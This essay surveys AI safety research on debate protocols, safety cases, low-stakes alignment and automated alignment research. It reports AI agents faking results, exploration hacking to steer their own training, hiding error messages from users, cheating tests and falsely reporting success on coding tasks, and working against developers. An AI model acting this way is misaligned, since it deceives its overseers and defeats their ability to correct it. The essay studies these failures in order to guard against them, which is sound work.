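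A reader pointed out that true claims about narrow subjects may be impossible to defend. Suppose the debate is about whether one program ever stops running. The relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can mark every one of them. Questions about hacked cameras could be equally rare under μ. Alice then could not establish that a camera had been hacked, even if she knew it had.

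The same reader asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. According to the reply, larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers to compare with, provided the developer knows μ. Otherwise, the developer could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. This second option, described in the reply as one that "isn't amazing", finds the highest error rate at which the method is still useful, but gives no evidence that people's actual error rate is lower.

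### The debate safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system will be safe where its developer plans to use it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They want to rule out sabotage, such as faked results. The agent works for, say, 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, then sends back something like a research paper. The developer resets the datacentre after each run.

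The sketch rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play nearly as well as possible.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use because training continues.
4. In this setting, that error rate is too low to cause unacceptable harm.

The human labels matter most for the second claim. Since nobody can check all the agent's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical procedure in which a judge evaluates every argument and counterargument. They need to show that debate gives nearly the same results as this procedure, and that the procedure usually gives correct answers.

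The judges have to be good enough for the procedure to find the truth. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they concentrate on systematic ones. Because the judge would be an AI model that simulates people, they need to bound both people's errors about the world and the model's errors about people. Researchers could measure people's errors with trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, but the results might not carry over to subjects without checkable answers. In those subjects, researchers could look for known biases but would miss unknown ones. Nobody knows what error rate would be low enough. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

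An earlier essay, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), suggested that debate might help strong judges and mislead weak ones. In one of its informal trials, on a computer science question, a layperson who was present throughout the debate believed the lying debater because of a misunderstanding about the question. More recent evidence about AI judges is consistent with this suggestion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports tests of seven ways to combine AI judges, some of which the researchers had given correct beliefs and others wrong ones. During debate, accuracy rose by 4.0 to 7.9 percentage points among judges given correct beliefs and fell by 1.7 to 12.6 points among those given wrong ones. As the title indicates, people did better, so the results are more encouraging for human judges than for models that stand in for them.

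The first claim depends on the model not manipulating its own training data. People can only reward or correct the answers a model gives, so if it deliberately avoids a good counterargument, training never reinforces that counterargument. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably. A partial test is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's score hardly falls, that is evidence that she was not exploration hacking.

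They conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that developers tend to use alignment safety cases to justify a system they have already built, whereas established safety engineering manages hazards throughout a system's life. For training data, the established approach would mean designing the labelling process around possible errors from the start.

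### Conclusions that depend on too few answers

Buhl and colleagues also have to assume that small errors in a debate's intermediate steps do not change its outcome. The protocol they had in mind appeared a month later in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater breaks a claim into smaller ones, the other estimates the probability of each, and a human judgement replaces those estimates in the final round. The protocol is meant to stop a debater from winning with an argument whose flaw neither side can find, but it gives no answer if the outcome is too sensitive to small errors.

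*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption a rule of the game. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from those she listed as supporting the claim, the chance that she was wrong about it is at least (1/6) / (2/3), or 1 in 4. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rule, Bob wins by showing that so few mistakes could reverse her result.

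The debate can continue through several levels, with each smaller claim broken down in turn. If Bob's chance is at least 1 in 4 at each of three levels, he exposes a lie at least once in 64 attempts on average. Repeating the debate 200 times would give him about a 96% chance of exposing it. A person would judge one claim each time, or 200 in all, whereas checking everything would require almost a million judgements if every claim rested on 99 others. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses people's judgements only by asking for them.

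Under similar conditions, the second debater may be unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study procedures whose result stays the same even if any fraction ε of the human answers changes. To misreport the result, an AI system must then misreport more than that fraction of the answers. If ε is 1%, checking 300 answers at random has about a 95% chance of finding one of the false answers. The full protocol must also verify that the system asked the right questions. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people, but neither method corrects a mistake that most people share.

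Both papers show how to verify that an AI system has reached the conclusion that people's answers support. That conclusion can still be false if people are systematically wrong about more than the tolerated share of those answers.

### Fresh labels and low stakes

The third and fourth claims of the safety case use an idea from *Low stakes alignment* (2021), in which Christiano considers situations where any small number of decisions matters little. In these situations, the developer can keep labelling the decisions the model makes and retraining on them. When the questions change, the model may do badly for a while, but it adapts before serious harm occurs, so the developer does not have to anticipate every kind of question.

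Suppose the most harm any decision can do is h, the model makes k decisions before the developer can retrain it on the results, and it makes T decisions altogether. With a perfect measure of how good each decision was, Christiano's target is

total harm compared with an aligned model ≤ about h × k × √T

The average harm per decision then shrinks as T grows. Researchers have proved this for simpler kinds of learning but not for neural networks, although Christiano expects something similar to be true of them.

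Fresh labels solve the problem of changing questions, but they can be as wrong as the old ones. Buhl and colleagues add a term for a remaining error rate, ε′:

total harm ≤ about h × k × √T + h × ε′ × T

If k is 100 and ε′ is 1%, the two terms are equal after 100 million decisions. After 10 billion, the second is ten times the first, because the harm from uncorrected errors accumulates at a constant rate while the harm from adapting to new questions grows more slowly.

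Low stakes also require that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources. Christiano warns that even then, the situation could get worse in thousands of small steps that people do not understand. A later comment on the essay argues that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem, but this claim is hard to judge without a way to measure the errors people cannot see.

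To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible. Suppose that sabotage takes ten bad actions in one run of 1,000 actions, and that 0.1% of all actions are bad. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But an agent with the same average error rate could take ten bad actions in one run out of ten and none in the rest, so one run in ten would end in sabotage. The developer therefore needs to know how much the error rate can vary between runs, as well as the average.

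### Labellers who see only part of the situation

People who reason perfectly may still give bad labels because they lack information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied training on human preferences when the model can see everything but the person cannot. In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages.

Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure −6, and not attempting the installation 0. If the user thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, the log seems worth 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6, so the user prefers it to a visible failure. Training on the user's preferences then teaches the assistant to hide failures, although this makes the user worse off. The preference reverses only if the user thinks that more than five-sixths of empty logs hide a failure.

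To generalise this, Lang and colleagues compare a policy's true value with its apparent value, which is what the person expects it to be worth after seeing the available evidence. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Training searches for the policy with the highest apparent value. If that policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the truly best policy, then overestimation minus underestimation must be larger for the trained policy. People must therefore overestimate the trained policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both.

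Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation, and the hidden error message is an example. They call the second overjustification, in which the model sacrifices real value to show people it is doing well. For instance, an assistant might fill the log with details the user does not want, because the user would otherwise suspect it of skipping a step. The theorem assumes that the number of comparisons is unlimited and that the same events always produce the same evidence.

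The developer could try to correct for what people cannot see. Lang and colleagues prove that this sometimes works, but can fail even if the developer knows exactly what people believe when they see each piece of evidence. Suppose two outcomes look identical to a person, who considers them equally likely. Values of 10 and 0 produce the same preferences as values of 0 and 10, because both pairs average 5. If no other comparison separates the two outcomes, more labels will not help, and the result depends on inductive bias.

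Training that allowed for the person's limited view found the best policy in three of four simulated cases, while ordinary training found it in none. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, since the preferences did not fully determine the answer. They suggest combining cheap labels based on partial evidence with some expensive ones based on full evidence. People could also ask the model about what they cannot see, but they would have to solve the problem that the SmartVault illustrates before they could rely on its answers.

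### When AI systems do the safety research

Several AI companies hope to have AI agents do much of the research on making later systems safe, and people would then have to judge that research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could produce convincing but false evidence of safety even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Many of the tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. If agents were trained to satisfy reviewers, the errors that remained would tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

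For example, suppose agents make 1,000 errors, of which 900 are obvious and 100 are subtle. Reviewers catch 99% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones, so they miss 9 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones. If training removes all the obvious errors, the share that reviewers miss rises from 10% to 90%, but the number they miss falls from 99 to 90. The research is slightly more reliable, although review is much less useful as a check. The research becomes less reliable only if training also creates enough new, convincing errors to outweigh this drop. That is a realistic possibility, since in the 2024 experiments on training for human approval, models became more persuasive without becoming more correct.

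Bowkis and colleagues also point to failures on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, and reviewers may not think to look for them. An agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

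Even correct studies can mislead if people combine them wrongly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is secretly working against its developers, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on the same untested assumption, they may count as only one paper, and the chance would be 33%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to overlap more than human research does, because AI agents share training data and internal parameters. They also say that existing debate protocols do not handle such overlap well.

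In a comment on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a LessWrong summary of the paper, one reader said that people will know AI-generated research is unreliable and trust it less. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones. On this view, the main harm is lost productivity rather than false confidence. But reviewers would have to discount the research by roughly the right amount, which is hard if they can't estimate how many errors they have missed.

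Another reader, who works on verifying physical AI systems, thought part of the problem was easier than the paper suggests, because engineers can measure how many of the relevant situations their tests cover and keep searching for kinds of situation they have overlooked. The reader accepted that this does not solve the problem of overlapping evidence or show whether a test measures the right thing. A third reader was more pessimistic, citing the models banks used to price bundles of loans before 2008. The estimates in those models came from a period when house prices had only risen, so combining the results more carefully would not have revealed the danger.

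Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about experimental work because much of it resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. In reply to this kind of optimism, Bowkis and colleagues argue that science often corrects its mistakes through repeated testing, but a wrong judgement about a dangerous system could cause a catastrophe before anyone corrects it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* makes a similar point about tasks where it is unsafe to try something and observe the outcome.

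Bowkis and colleagues propose tests that could measure part of the problem now. Non-experts could review work that experts can mark reliably, or agents could work on research questions that people answered after the agents' training data ends. One team could also hide errors in a set of papers for another team to look for with AI assistance. These tests would show which errors people miss when somebody knows the answer, and whether a new review method helps.
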